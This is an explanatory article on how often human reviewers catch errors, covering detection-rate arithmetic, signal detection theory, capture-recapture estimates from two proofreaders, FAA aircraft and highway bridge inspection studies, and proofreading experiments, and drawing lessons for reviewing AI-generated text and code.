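# How often human reviewers catch errors: measured detection rates and what they imply for checking AI work

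## What a detection rate is and how it is measured

A reviewer's detection rate is the share of the errors in a piece of work that the reviewer finds. Reviewers include inspectors who look over machined parts, editors who read proofs, pharmacists who compare filled prescriptions with doctors' orders, and programmers who read each other's code. Researchers have studied how well people inspect things since the early twentieth century. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, reports an error rate of 20 to 30 percent in most industrial inspection tasks.

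Detection rates have a new use now that people review a great deal of work written by large language models, which are programs that write text and code on request. To learn what share of an AI system's mistakes reviewers will find, a researcher needs to know how many mistakes the reviewers found and how many there were. Counting the mistakes they found is easy, and most of the difficulty in this field comes from working out how many there were.

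### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 customer questions and 50 of the answers contain an error. A reviewer reads all 1,000 and marks the ones that look wrong.

| | Reviewer marks it as wrong | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer contains an error | 40 (hits) | 10 (misses) | 50 |
| Answer is correct | 19 (false alarms) | 931 | 950 |

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 answers, 50 of which are wrong, and marks 40 of the wrong answers and 19 of the correct ones as wrong. The detection rate, or hit rate, is the share of wrong answers the reviewer catches, which is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. The miss rate is the remaining 20 percent. A false alarm is a correct answer marked as wrong, so the false alarm rate is 19 out of the 950 correct answers, or 2 percent.

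These figures can depend on the unit counted. If one answer contains three errors and the reviewer spots one, the detection rate for that answer is 100% when researchers count answers and 33% when they count errors. A false alarm rate also requires a number of correct items, which continuous text doesn't supply because an item could be a word or a claim. Some studies of documents leave out false alarms for this sort of reason or for simplicity. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), for example, researchers planted errors in psychology papers and counted how many of them AI reviewers found and missed, but did not measure false alarms.

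### Why "99 percent correct after checking" says little about the checker

The share of answers that are right after review does not show how well the reviewer caught errors. Suppose a model gives 50 wrong answers in 1,000 and the reviewer catches 40 of them. Once those are corrected, 10 wrong answers remain, so 99 percent of the answers are right. If a better model had made only 10 mistakes and the reviewer had passed all 1,000 answers without reading them, 99 percent would also be right. The detection rate is 80 percent in the first case and zero in the second.

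The general relation is:

share correct after checking = 1 − (prevalence × miss rate)

Prevalence is the share of checked items that contain an error. The formula assumes that every error the reviewer catches is properly fixed, and that no false alarm leads anyone to spoil a correct answer. With a miss rate of 20 percent, 90 percent of items are right after checking if the prevalence is 50 percent, 99 percent if it is 5 percent, and 99.9 percent if it is 0.5 percent. The reviewer catches the same share of errors in each case. A company that switches to a better model can therefore see its after-checking figure improve even if its reviewers have stopped paying attention.

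### Finding out how many errors there were

*Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* notes that nobody can normally list all the faults in a computer program. The same is true of most reports and manuscripts. Researchers therefore plant errors themselves, ask an expert to check the material afterwards, or watch the work as it happens. Each method biases the measured rate.

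In a study with seeded (or planted) errors, the experimenter puts known errors into the material, gives it to reviewers who don't know where the errors are, and counts how many they report. The denominator of the detection rate is then exact for the seeded errors. If the material already had other errors, the experimenter may count it as a false alarm when a reviewer reports one. The detection rate also depends on how well the experimenter imitates real mistakes, and seeded errors can be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

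Seeded errors can be too easy to catch. The first 100 errors in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* were so basic that AI models found nearly all of them at once, and the researchers had to make harder ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a language model wrote contradictions into scientific papers, and the researchers worried that odd wording would give them away. They asked human raters to judge 50 of the contradictions, and the ratings for how well the text flowed were lower, as one would expect when a false sentence is added to a finished paragraph.

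Inserted errors can also be too hard to find. In the OpenAI study *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They told the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The team didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it still made the bugs noticeably harder to find. People found the inserted bugs harder to catch than bugs that human raters had already spotted in ChatGPT's ordinary output. This comparison may make natural bugs look easier to catch than they are, because it included only those that a person had already caught once. Any collection of "real" errors has this problem to some degree, because it leaves out the ones nobody noticed. *Is mutation an appropriate tool for testing experiments?* (2005) reports a similar result for test programs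 rather than human reviewers. Faults that people had seeded by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones.

A third problem is that seeded errors may be too neat. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), human annotators judged 164 of 196 machine-written faulty programs to be the work of real students. On average, they rated the imitations more plausible than the students' programs, 4.27 against 3.78. But the imitations were mostly clean, single-purpose logic bugs (46.4 percent were faults in a condition and 21.9 percent were faults at a boundary), while the students' own mistakes were messier. Seeded errors can therefore look natural individually even when the set as a whole has an unrealistic mix.

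The mix of errors strongly affects the detection rate. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded its planted errors from subtle to blatant. The strongest AI reviewers found 57 to 73 percent of the subtle errors, and the weakest found less than 5 percent even of the blatant ones. A detection rate therefore describes a particular reviewer facing a particular set of errors, and it is risky to apply it to another setting without checking what the errors were. Planting errors also tends to make them much more common than they are in daily work, and people miss a larger share of them when they are rare.

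An expert audit measures detection without planting errors. After the ordinary reviewer has finished, an expert checks the same material more carefully, and the total number of errors is taken to be everything that either of them found. Errors that both people miss are left out of this total, which makes the reviewer's detection rate look higher than it is. Suppose a document has 100 errors and the reviewer finds 60. If the expert finds 30 of the other 40, the reviewer's measured detection rate is 60 out of 90, or 67 percent, though the true rate is 60 percent. The bias can be substantial, since careful people do approve faulty work. The AI critics that McAleese and colleagues trained found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called "flawless".

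Measurements by direct observation come mostly from hospitals. In the procedure described in *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients*, an observer follows a nurse who is giving out medicines, writes down each dose, and then compares the notes with the prescriptions. Any dose that departs from the order counts as an error, whether or not the nurse noticed it. This method finds far more errors than relying on staff to report their own mistakes. *Systematic review of medication safety assessment methods* covers 28 studies comparing ways of detecting problems with medicines. Direct observation found the most problems and incident reports found the fewest, though the information in incident reports was generally more specific.

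However, people may behave differently when they know someone is watching. *Intravenous Medication Administration Errors in Hospitalised Patients* lists this, the Hawthorne effect, as a reason why observed staff might make fewer errors than usual. A reviewer under observation might likewise check more carefully, which would raise the measured detection rate. The method also requires something to compare the work against, such as a prescription, and an open-ended essay from a language model has no equivalent.

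The choice of method can change a study's conclusion. *Methodological variability in detecting prescribing errors when evaluating computerised physician order entry* (2009) used four methods to study a hospital's move to prescribing by computer, and each method found mostly different errors. The errors that staff recorded as they worked suggested that the move had cut the risk of error by 50 percent. A retrospective review suggested a cut of 12 percent, and all four methods combined suggested 26 percent.

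### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

Even when measured perfectly, a detection rate depends on both how well the reviewer can tell wrong work from correct work and how readily the reviewer calls work wrong. A reviewer who marks every answer wrong has a detection rate of 100 percent, even if they can't tell wrong answers from correct ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the 1950s, separates this ability from the readiness to call work wrong.

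The theory starts from the idea that each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong items give more evidence on average, but the amounts vary, so some correct items look suspicious and some wrong items look fine. The reviewer sets a threshold, the decision criterion, and marks anything above it. The distance between the average evidence from wrong items and the average from correct ones, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

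d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.98) is about 2. The value c is the location of the criterion. It is zero when the reviewer leans neither way, negative when the reviewer marks things as errors readily, and positive when the reviewer is reluctant to mark them.

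*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives an example of a memory test with faces, and the same arithmetic applies to a reviewer checking 100 AI-written answers, half of them wrong. Reviewer A has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false alarm rate of 0.16, so A finds 42 of the 50 errors and marks 8 correct answers as wrong. Reviewer B has a hit rate of 0.98 and a false alarm rate of 0.50, so B finds 49 errors and marks 25 correct answers as wrong. B has the higher detection rate, but A makes more right decisions, 84% against 74%. The two are equally good at telling wrong answers from correct ones, because d′ is about 2 for both: about 1 − (−1) for A and about 2 − 0 for B. They differ only in criterion, which is how readily they mark an answer as wrong, with c at 0 for A and about −1 for B.

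A third reviewer with the same d′, but with the criterion shifted by the same amount in the other direction, would have a false alarm rate of 2 percent and a detection rate of 50 percent. This reviewer would seem very reliable to colleagues because nearly every complaint would be justified, but would miss half of the errors.

The distinction between sensitivity and criterion matters because the remedies differ. Instructions and incentives can move a reviewer's criterion, but the reviewer then catches more errors only by raising more false alarms as well. To catch more errors with fewer false alarms, the reviewer has to get better at telling faulty items from sound ones. Stanislaw and Todorov use the example of factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change of criterion, and the remedies for that would not work if the inspectors' sensitivity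 had dropped.

Calculating d′ assumes that the evidence follows a normal distribution for both wrong and correct items, and that the two distributions are equally spread out. Simple yes-or-no judgements can't test either assumption. The calculation also needs correct items in the test. Wixted calls it a surprisingly common mistake to test people on only one of the two kinds of item. If a study reports how many seeded errors reviewers found but not their false alarms, readers can't tell whether a reviewer is good at distinguishing wrong items from correct ones or just flags items readily.

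### Estimating unseen errors from two readers

There is also a way to estimate the total number of errors without seeding, audits or observers. It needs two reviewers who work separately. The mathematician George Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, set it out in a single page. Let the unknown total be M. The first reader notices any given misprint with probability p and the second with probability q. If the first finds A misprints, the second finds B, and C of these are the same ones, then A should be about pM, B about qM, and C about pqM. Multiply A by B, divide by C, and the probabilities cancel:

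M ≈ AB / C

Suppose the first reader finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 20 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 20 = 36. Together the readers found 30 + 24 − 20 = 34 different errors, so about two remain unseen. The first reader's estimated detection rate is 30 out of 36, or 83 percent, and the second's is 24 out of 36, or 67 percent.

According to Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*, demographers had been using the same formula to estimate numbers of births and deaths. The formula fails when the lists have no entries in common, because C, the number of shared entries, is then zero. Polya gave no rigorous theorem for the approximation, but *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) provides one.

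The estimate relies on C being about pqM, which holds only if the two readers' chances of noticing an error are independent. Polya calls this independence an "essential assumption". If the text contained 24 more errors that neither reader ever notices, such as wrong dates that neither thinks to look up, the counts would still be 30, 24 and 20, and the estimate would still be 36. But the true total would be 60, with 26 errors unseen instead of two, and the first reader's detection rate would be 50 percent instead of 83.

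The readers needn't be completely blind to the hard errors for this to happen. Take 100 errors, half of them easy, which each reader catches 90 percent of the time, and half hard, which each catches 30 percent of the time. Each reader finds 60 on average and they share 45, so the formula gives a total of 80. It implies that 5 errors remain when 25 do. (The bias can run the other way if the two readers have opposite strengths, because then their lists overlap too little.)

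Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, calculated how far an average detection rate can overstate what repeated readings will catch. Most readers will notice "adn" far more easily than a slip in a long German journal title or a wrong cross-reference to an equation. The errors that survive each reading are therefore mostly the ones that are hard to notice, and the next reading catches a smaller share of them. In one of his cases, the chance of catching an error averages 90 percent but varies from error to error. Four readings then leave about 22 errors in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if the chance were 90 percent for every error.

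### Subtle errors, wrong and missing

The hard errors in these examples are subtle errors, which matter a great deal for AI output. A subtle error looks like correct work, and a reviewer can find it only by comparing the content with a source, a requirement or the facts. "Adn" isn't subtle, because a reader can spot it from the page alone.

Several of the planted errors in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) fit the definition. In one, the researchers changed a "2.25× speed-up" in the opening pages of a paper to "2.5×" and left the results section alone. In another, they changed "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods". Both new sentences read naturally, and a reader can tell they are false only by checking the results. By contrast, anyone who knows that the usual cut-off for significance is 0.05 can see that the claim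 that a method "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)" contradicts itself.

Code can also look correct when it is wrong. McAleese and colleagues show ChatGPT's answer to a request for a function that opens files only inside one particular folder. The code runs, and it checks whether the file's path begins with the folder's name, which looks like a sensible precaution. But files in a different folder whose name starts with the same letters would also pass the check, so the function can open files it was supposed to block.

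In all of these cases the error is wrong content, such as a number, a claim or a line of code, that a reviewer could pick out and check. An error can also be missing content. When the first errors in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* proved too easy, the researchers found that they had to delete text from the papers as well as insert mistakes to get good ones. A careful reviewer should notice that important information is missing, even though no sentence in the paper is false. If a language model summarises a contract and leaves out the penalty for ending it early, a reviewer can check every sentence of the summary against the contract and find them all accurate. To catch the omission, the reviewer has to go through the contract clause by clause and ask whether the summary should have mentioned each one.

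## Industrial inspection: searching for defects and judging them

To catch an error, a reviewer has to look at the place where it is and then recognise that something there is wrong. People who study factory inspection call these steps search and decision. If a contract summary leaves out a clause, a reviewer who checks the summary without opening the contract fails at search, while one who reads the clause but wrongly decides that the summary didn't need it fails at decision.

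Colin Drury, who spent his career studying inspectors at the University at Buffalo, combined the two in a model in 1975. An inspector catches a defect only if the search reaches it and the decision then goes the right way, so the probabilities multiply:

P(caught) = P(found) × P(judged a defect, once found)

False alarms work similarly, since an inspector can reject a good part only after noticing something suspicious on it. See and colleagues report that the model also predicted how well airport staff screen baggage. Across 11 data sets, its predictions correlated with the real hits and false alarms at better than 0.8 in all but one case. A correlation that high means the model is good at distinguishing harder inspection jobs from easier ones, though its predicted rates could still be off. Drury wrote that part of the paper, so he was assessing his own model.

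### How long to keep searching

The simplest account of search assumes that the inspector's eyes jump around the part at random. Each time they rest on a spot, the inspector sees clearly only a small area around it. Say each of these pauses, or fixations, has a small chance p of landing close enough to the defect to reveal it. The chance of missing the defect n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very nearly exp(−pn) when p is small. If a fixation lasts s seconds, an inspector makes t/s of them in t seconds. The chance of having found the defect by then is

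P(found by time t) = 1 − exp(−t/τ), where τ = s/p

The quantity τ (tau) is the average time to find the defect. If each fixation lasts 0.3 seconds and has one chance in a thousand of revealing the defect, τ is 300 seconds, or 5 minutes. Suppose the inspector also correctly judges 85 percent of the defects found.

| Minutes of searching | Chance of finding the defect | Chance of finding it and judging it correctly |
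|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 54% |
| 10 | 86% | 74% |
| 15 | 95% | 81% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 85% |

The first five minutes of searching raises the detection rate by 54 percentage points, the next five by 20, and the five after that by 7. Further searching can't raise the rate above 85 percent, because the inspector looks at the remaining defects and accepts them.

Each kind of defect has its own τ. If a faint scratch takes 20 minutes to find on average, an inspector who searches for 15 minutes will find it only 53 percent of the time. Some errors have no finite τ for a given way of checking. For example, a reader who never opens the cited source won't detect a misquoted figure, however long they study it.

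Random search is also inefficient because the eyes return to places they have already covered. In the example above, 1,000 fixations would cover the whole part once if none overlapped. An inspector who swept the part methodically and always noticed the defect on reaching it would be certain to find it within five minutes, whereas an inspector searching at random would have a 63 percent chance. Real inspectors fall somewhere between the two.

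### Twelve inspectors and a Boeing 737

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, paid for an experiment that measured search and decision separately, described in its *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996). Twelve working inspectors from four airlines each spent two days in a hangar in Albuquerque, mostly inspecting a retired Boeing 737 that had made more than 46,000 flights. They followed job cards like the ones they used at work, took as long as they considered normal, and put a numbered sticker on anything they would report. The researchers filmed them.

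One job used test panels built to imitate a seam in the aircraft's skin. The panels had 117 cracks long enough to show beyond the rivet heads, and the researchers knew the position and length of each. The inspectors found between 22 and 77 of these cracks (19 to 66 percent), and the average was 46 percent. The true average is slightly higher, because one low-scoring inspector mostly marked cracked rivets without counting the cracks at each one. The inspectors also marked between 2 and 40 of the 382 places that had no crack.

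To separate search from decision, the researchers went through the film rivet by rivet. They counted a failure of search when an inspector moved past a cracked rivet without pausing, and a failure of decision when the inspector stopped, moved the flashlight or leaned in for another look, but then left the rivet unmarked. Among the eleven inspectors whose film was usable, search succeeded on 44 to 69 percent of the cracked rivets, with a median of 49 percent. Once they had stopped at a cracked rivet, the median inspector judged it correctly 93 percent of the time, and three inspectors judged every one correctly.

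So most of the misses on this task were cracks that the inspectors never stopped to consider. The split may exaggerate the share of misses due to search, because an inspector who noticed a mark and dismissed it at a glance would also have moved on without pausing. But the gap between the two medians is large.

The FAA's figures for four of the inspectors show how different people's results can be:

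| Inspector | Panel cracks found (of 117) | False calls on panels | Search success | Correct decisions on cracks found | Flaws found on the aircraft (of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 3 | 49% | 44% | 34 |
| 6 | 73 | 40 | 60% | 100% | 22 |
| 7 | 69 | 2 | 53% | 100% | 28 |
| 9 | 77 | 29 | film unusable | film unusable | 10 |

Inspectors 6 and 7 found similar numbers of cracks, but Inspector 6 made twenty times as many false calls. On the usable film, he marked every sound rivet that he stopped at. The two inspectors differed in their decision criterion. False calls are less serious here than the term suggests, because the inspectors often said that they would check the spot with an electronic instrument before anyone repaired it.

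Inspector 2 found the fewest cracks in the panels but tied for the most flaws on the aircraft, while Inspector 9 found the most cracks in the panels and the fewest flaws on the aircraft. The FAA researchers thought that Inspector 2 expected cracks to look different from the ones in the panels, since his trouble there was in deciding whether something was a crack. They attributed Inspector 9's result on the aircraft partly to posture. Inspector 9 disliked discomfort and tended to look from farther away than the others, who took pains to get their eyes close to the metal.

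Eleven of the twelve also checked 98 tie-clips, small fittings inside the roof of the fuselage. Instrument tests confirmed cracks in 24. Each inspector found 12 to 21 of these, or 70 percent on average. Their scores on the tie-clips had no significant correlation with their scores on the panels, so an airline that tested its inspectors on one of these jobs would have learned little about how they would do on the other.

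On the aircraft itself, all twelve inspectors reported a frame that had broken in two, but only three reported another clearly visible crack, about three-quarters of an inch long and about five inches above the break. It is unclear how many of the other nine missed it, because at least one moved on after remarking that mechanics would replace the whole frame anyway. Five of the twelve reported a crack on a bulkhead, which was partly hidden by other parts but ran just where the job card's drawing showed a typical crack. One inspector went to fetch a magnifying glass to look for a crack that he expected from experience, and overlooked a 1.5-inch crack three inches above the spot.

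There was no independent record of most of the aircraft's cracks. The list of 64 flaws includes 49 cracks that were added because at least one of the twelve inspectors had found them. On average, an inspector who checked the area found 32 percent of these 49, and the real rate must be lower, since the list omits any crack that all twelve missed. Thirteen of the 49 were each found by only one inspector, so there were probably others that no one found.

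Crack length, which engineers use to predict detection, predicted it well on the panels but poorly on the aircraft. The researchers estimated that an inspector has a 50 percent chance of finding a crack 0.13 inches long on the panels (95 percent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.14) and 4.5 inches long on the aircraft (2 to 72). Each panel had one kind of surface and one kind of defect. The cracks on the aircraft were scattered among brackets, wiring and corrosion, and their location probably mattered more than their length.

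### Where "20 to 30 percent" comes from

An average inspector in the panel test missed about half of the cracks, and the inspectors checking tie-clips missed 30 percent. People usually quote an error rate of 20 to 30 percent for inspection, which See and colleagues credit to Drury and Fox (1975), an edited volume of papers on quality control. The figure seems to sum up what researchers had found in factories by the mid-1970s, when inspectors mostly checked manufactured goods by eye. It doesn't come from a single experiment, so it has no sample size or margin of error of its own.

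"Error rate" is ambiguous too. It could mean the share of all parts that inspectors misjudge or the share of defective parts that they miss. In a factory where 5 percent of parts are defective, an inspector who missed every defect and raised no false alarms would misjudge only 5 percent of parts. Misjudging 20 or 30 percent of all parts would take many false alarms, and Judi See and colleagues say that misses are much more common than false alarms in manufacturing. The figure therefore makes most sense as a miss rate, which is how people tend to use it. It also fits the "industry average" detection rate of 80 percent that See uses in her own work.

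See and colleagues also cite a minimum error rate of one in a thousand from Swain and Guttmann (1983), and say it applies mainly to very simple accept-or-reject tasks. That is 200 to 300 times lower than the usual range. The model may explain the gap. If the item is small, the inspector knows where to look, and the fault is obvious, the inspector is unlikely to fail at either search or decision. Most inspection jobs lack at least one of those features.

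Even when a test is sensitive, the person reading the result can miss defects. In liquid penetrant testing, an inspector coats a part with a liquid that seeps into surface cracks and makes them visible. See and colleagues call it one of the most sensitive ways to find surface flaws, but cite work from 2000 that put detection at only around 50 percent.

### Inspecting parts for nuclear weapons

*Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (Judi See, 2015) reports the first published measurements of how well inspectors check parts for US nuclear weapons. Eighty-two inspectors from the weapons programme each examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85 percent of the defective parts, a little above the industry average of 80 percent. They also rejected 35 percent of the good parts, which See describes as far more scrap than inspection usually produces.

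A hit rate of 0.85 and a false alarm rate of 0.35 give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 and a criterion of about −0.3, so the inspectors leaned towards rejecting parts. If they had had the same sensitivity but rejected only 5 percent of the sound parts, they would have caught about 41 percent of the defects. This calculation is rough, because it treats 82 people as a single inspector and relies on the usual assumptions about normal distributions, but it suggests that the 85 percent hit rate is due in large part to the inspectors' willingness to reject sound parts.

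That willingness to reject parts would be expensive on a production line with few defects. If 50 of every 1,000 parts were defective, these inspectors would reject about 43 defective parts and 333 good ones. Almost nine in ten rejected parts would be good.

*Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014), a set of slides presented while the experiment was still running, describes the work in more detail. The parts were small foil tabs from components that matter for both detonation and safety. The inspectors had all done visual inspection regularly for at least a year, and they first trained on the task until they reached 90 percent accuracy. Each then examined 100 tabs, taking about a minute per tab. They decided whether each tab was defective, named the defects, rated their confidence, and talked through what they were thinking. Accuracy ranged from roughly 10 percent for some kinds of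 defect to 90 percent for others, though See warned that these preliminary figures might change.

In the second part of the experiment, each inspector examined 40 tabs that a previous inspector had judged with low or medium confidence. This was meant to give much of the benefit of a second inspection without reinspecting every tab. (The 100 and the 40 presumably make up the 140 parts in the published study.) Early results suggested that this might improve accuracy, but in the published paper See concluded that it was neither an effective nor an efficient way to do so.

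The search-plus-decision model provides one possible explanation. Confidence is a useful guide to doubtful decisions, where an inspector has seen a mark but isn't sure how to judge it. An inspector whose eyes never reached the defect may be quite confident that the tab is good, so sending only the doubtful tabs to a second person would not catch those misses. The same worry applies to any plan that relies on reviewers to say when their own work needs checking.

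### Cracks in bridges

The lowest detection rate in this literature comes from road bridges. In *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I* (2001), a study for the US Federal Highway Administration, Mark Moore and colleagues had 49 bridge inspectors from 25 state agencies carry out ten tasks on seven bridges in Virginia and Pennsylvania. Six were routine inspections, in which the inspector mainly gives each part of the bridge a condition rating. Two were in-depth inspections, closer examinations that agencies order to find specific defects such as cracks. The other two followed the inspectors' own state procedures.

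In the in-depth inspections, only 3.9 percent of weld inspections correctly identified the signs of cracking. The FHWA researchers concluded that such inspections are unlikely to find many of the defects for which agencies order them, and that many would find nothing a routine inspection wouldn't. Accuracy varied with how thoroughly inspectors worked, how long they took, how they viewed the welds, whether they used a flashlight, and how comfortable they were with heights. Most of these factors affect whether an inspector gets a proper look at the weld, so search was probably a large part of the problem here too.

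In the routine inspections, the same part of a bridge received four or five different ratings on average. The researchers' statistical model predicts that only 68 percent of ratings will fall within one point of the average. A recently replaced expansion joint that could have earned a 9 received ratings from 3 to 8. On one bridge, 23 inspectors rated the top of a deck although less than 5 percent of it was visible. On other bridges, an inspector rated piers that didn't exist. The inspectors also struggled to measure damage that they knew was there. When 22 teams estimated how much of a bridge deck had delaminated, meaning that layers of the concrete had separated, six came within 5 percentage points of the researchers' figure.

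### What an average detection rate hides

An average rate covers up three kinds of variation, and each one changes what the number is good for.

Inspectors differ, so an average may describe none of them. The average detection rate in the panel test was 46 percent, but five of the twelve inspectors found about 60 percent or more and three found less than a third. Large differences between people also make remedies hard to test. The FAA researchers measured performance by the crack length that an inspector finds 90 percent of the time. They calculated that a second group of twelve would need a typical length 27 percent shorter or 37 percent longer than the first group's before they could call the difference real. Any smaller improvement could be due to chance in which inspectors took part.

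Defects also differ in how easy they are to catch, so an inspector's average detection rate depends on the mix. Suppose an inspector catches 90 percent of one kind of defect and 10 percent of another, as some of the foil-tab results suggest. If four out of five defects are the easy kind, the inspector's detection rate is 74 percent. If four out of five are the hard kind, it is 26 percent. If a factory fixed the cause of its easy defects, its inspectors' detection rate would fall sharply even though they were working exactly as before.

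A single inspector's results also change from one occasion to the next. See reviewed the literature since the 1950s and reports in her 2014 slides that defect detection is "not stable over time". How much a second look by the same inspector helps depends on whether the misses are random. Suppose an inspector catches 70 percent of defects. If every defect has a 70 percent chance of being caught on each look, and the looks are independent, a second look raises the rate to 91 percent. If the inspector always catches the same 70 percent, a second look adds nothing. The instability suggests that some misses are random and another look could catch them, but the defect types with 10 percent accuracy suggest that inspectors would miss others almost every time.

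According to reports in the literature, no defect is detected by all inspectors. On the 737, however, all twelve inspectors reported both the broken frame and corrosion on a fitting at one of the bulkheads.

FHWA found that bridge inspectors were more consistent, in that those who noticed small, detailed defects on one bridge tended to notice them on others. The same was true of large problems with a bridge's dimensions. This fits the 737 results if skill carries over to similar defects but much less to different ones.

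### Which remedies have measured effects

Researchers have had little success in identifying good inspectors in advance. Ann Speed's team, whose work See and colleagues describe, collected data from more than 1,000 airport security officers at ten airports. No test or group of tests of visual search, eyesight, spatial reasoning and general intelligence explained more than 4 percent of the variation in accuracy. Smaller studies can show stronger relationships. In a separate FAA experiment with 24 aircraft workers, which used some of the same crack panels, those with better peripheral vision found more cracks (r = −0.61 between detection and the time they took on a vision test, where a longer time means worse vision). But among the inspectors checking tie-clips on the 737, those with better peripheral vision tended to find fewer defects.

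That experiment mainly tested whether better lighting helped. The FAA researchers gave the 24 workers, half of them qualified inspectors, ten minutes on each of four sets of panels. Each person worked in dim and bright surroundings, using both an ordinary flashlight lens and a new one designed to spread the beam evenly. Detection stayed between 45 and 49 percent in all four conditions, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Qualified inspectors did only slightly better than the other workers, finding 50 percent of the cracks compared with 45 percent.

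According to the search law, more time should help, but the evidence from the 737 is mixed. The time an inspector spent on the panels didn't predict how many cracks he found. This doesn't necessarily contradict the law, which describes what happens when one inspector searches for longer, because a slow inspector may have a longer τ than a quick one. Inspectors who took longer over all their jobs did find more cracked tie-clips (rank correlation 0.77), though this could reflect a careful temperament as much as the extra time. See and colleagues note that inspectors who have too little time miss defects and those who have too much raise false alarms.

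Telling inspectors where to look takes little effort, and there are a few signs that it works. One inspector, who often referred to his job cards, said the diagram on one of them had led him to the hidden crack in the bulkhead. Another said he had finished a job surprisingly early, and he reread the card after a researcher reacted with disbelief. He had skipped part of the area, and when he went back he reported three more problems. These are anecdotes, and the FAA researchers said they had too few inspectors to compare ways of using the cards statistically. They still recommended going back to the card at the end as a checklist.

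Training has better support, though the size of its effect is often unclear. Embrey (1976), in a thesis on industrial inspectors, found that they adjusted to changes between sessions if they got feedback, and to changes within a session if someone warned them beforehand. Some combinations of training methods also worked significantly better than others at teaching inspectors to shift their criterion or to tell good items from bad. In a simulated aircraft inspection that See and colleagues cite, novices searched better and found more defects after watching where experts moved their eyes. This training targets search, the weaker step for most of the 737 inspectors. Inspector 2, whose problem on the panels was with decisions, would have needed different training, such as practice with examples of real cracks.

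*Sample records for visual inspection process*, a collection of abstracts, describes a factory that was losing $298,240 a year to rejected products and changed several parts of its inspection work at once. It gave inspectors a fixed order in which to look at things, reduced glare and the use of magnifying glasses, and stopped having them inspect components that had already passed an electrical test. The percentage of defects at customers' sites fell, and so did the inspectors' headaches and eye strain. These results don't show which changes helped, and the percentage of defects at customers' sites isn't a detection rate.

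Another approach is to have a machine search and a person decide. In 1983, Drury tried automating the inspection of jet engine bearings and found that neither unaided people nor a fully automatic system did this well. Later work by his group found that people, sensors and computers together usually did better than any of them alone. However, See and colleagues warn that an inspector who only watches over a machine stops being an active participant, and that this may worsen the lapses of attention that come with long, uneventful watching.

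## Proofreading: misspellings, wrong words and copied data

Like factory inspectors, proofreaders have to search and decide, but they search by reading, and good readers don't look at every word. *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise* (Burgoyne, 2019), a dissertation on the mistakes that come with practised skills, reviews eye-tracking studies of reading. They found that a reader's eyes rest on a spot for a little under a quarter of a second and then jump about eight letters, and that proficient readers of English can skip up to a third of the words in a passage.

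Readers can skip words because they predict them. Most people can finish "Fool me once, shame on you. Fool me twice, shame on ..." without seeing the last word. A reader who fills in the right word from context may not notice that the printed one is wrong. In a 1976 experiment that Burgoyne describes, Alice Healy asked people to circle every letter t in short passages. They tended to miss the t in "the", a word so common that readers barely look at it.

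Harris and Perfetti (2016), in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, tested whether readers miss more misspellings in words they can predict. They planted 40 misspellings in a Wikipedia article about Al Gore and varied whether the reader could guess the misspelled word from the sentence. In the version where "systim" came after "solar", 87 percent of readers caught it, compared with 91 percent in the version where it came after "cosmos".

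Students found about 86 percent of all the misspellings in unpredictable words. In predictable words, they found 84 percent when the wrong letter was in the stressed syllable, the one that a speaker says with more force, and 77 percent when it was in an unstressed one. Harris and Perfetti think that readers who know which word is coming also know its stress pattern, and that this draws some attention to the stressed syllable. When they told students to read only for errors, the effect of stress disappeared, but students still found more errors in the unpredictable words. The largest gap between unpredictable and predictable words was only about 9 percentage points.

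### Misspellings, missing words and wrong words

The Al Gore article was 14 double-spaced pages long and took about 20 minutes to read. Besides the 40 misspellings, it had 10 missing words and 10 words that appeared twice in a row. Harris and Perfetti gave it to three groups of psychology students with different instructions.

| Instructions | Students analysed | Misspellings found | Missing words found | Repeated words found |
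|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the errors and understand the text | 71 | 83% | 52% | 48% |
| Find as many errors as possible | 52 | 84% | 57% | 54% |
| Understand the text, and please circle any errors you notice | 49 | 71% | 34% | 31% |

The students in the first two groups knew that words would be missing or repeated and had practised on a paragraph beforehand, but they still overlooked about half of these errors. A repeated word is visible on the page, but readers can only catch a missing word by noticing that the sentence doesn't work, and fluent readers tend to supply the word themselves.

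The third group is the closest to someone reading a document for its content, which is how many people read a chatbot's answer. Its detection rates are too high, because Harris and Perfetti left out another 14 students in the group who circled nothing. Counting those students as finding no errors would lower the detection rate for misspellings from 71 percent to about 55 percent. The first group's rates are also slightly high, because they exclude a few misspellings that very few readers caught.

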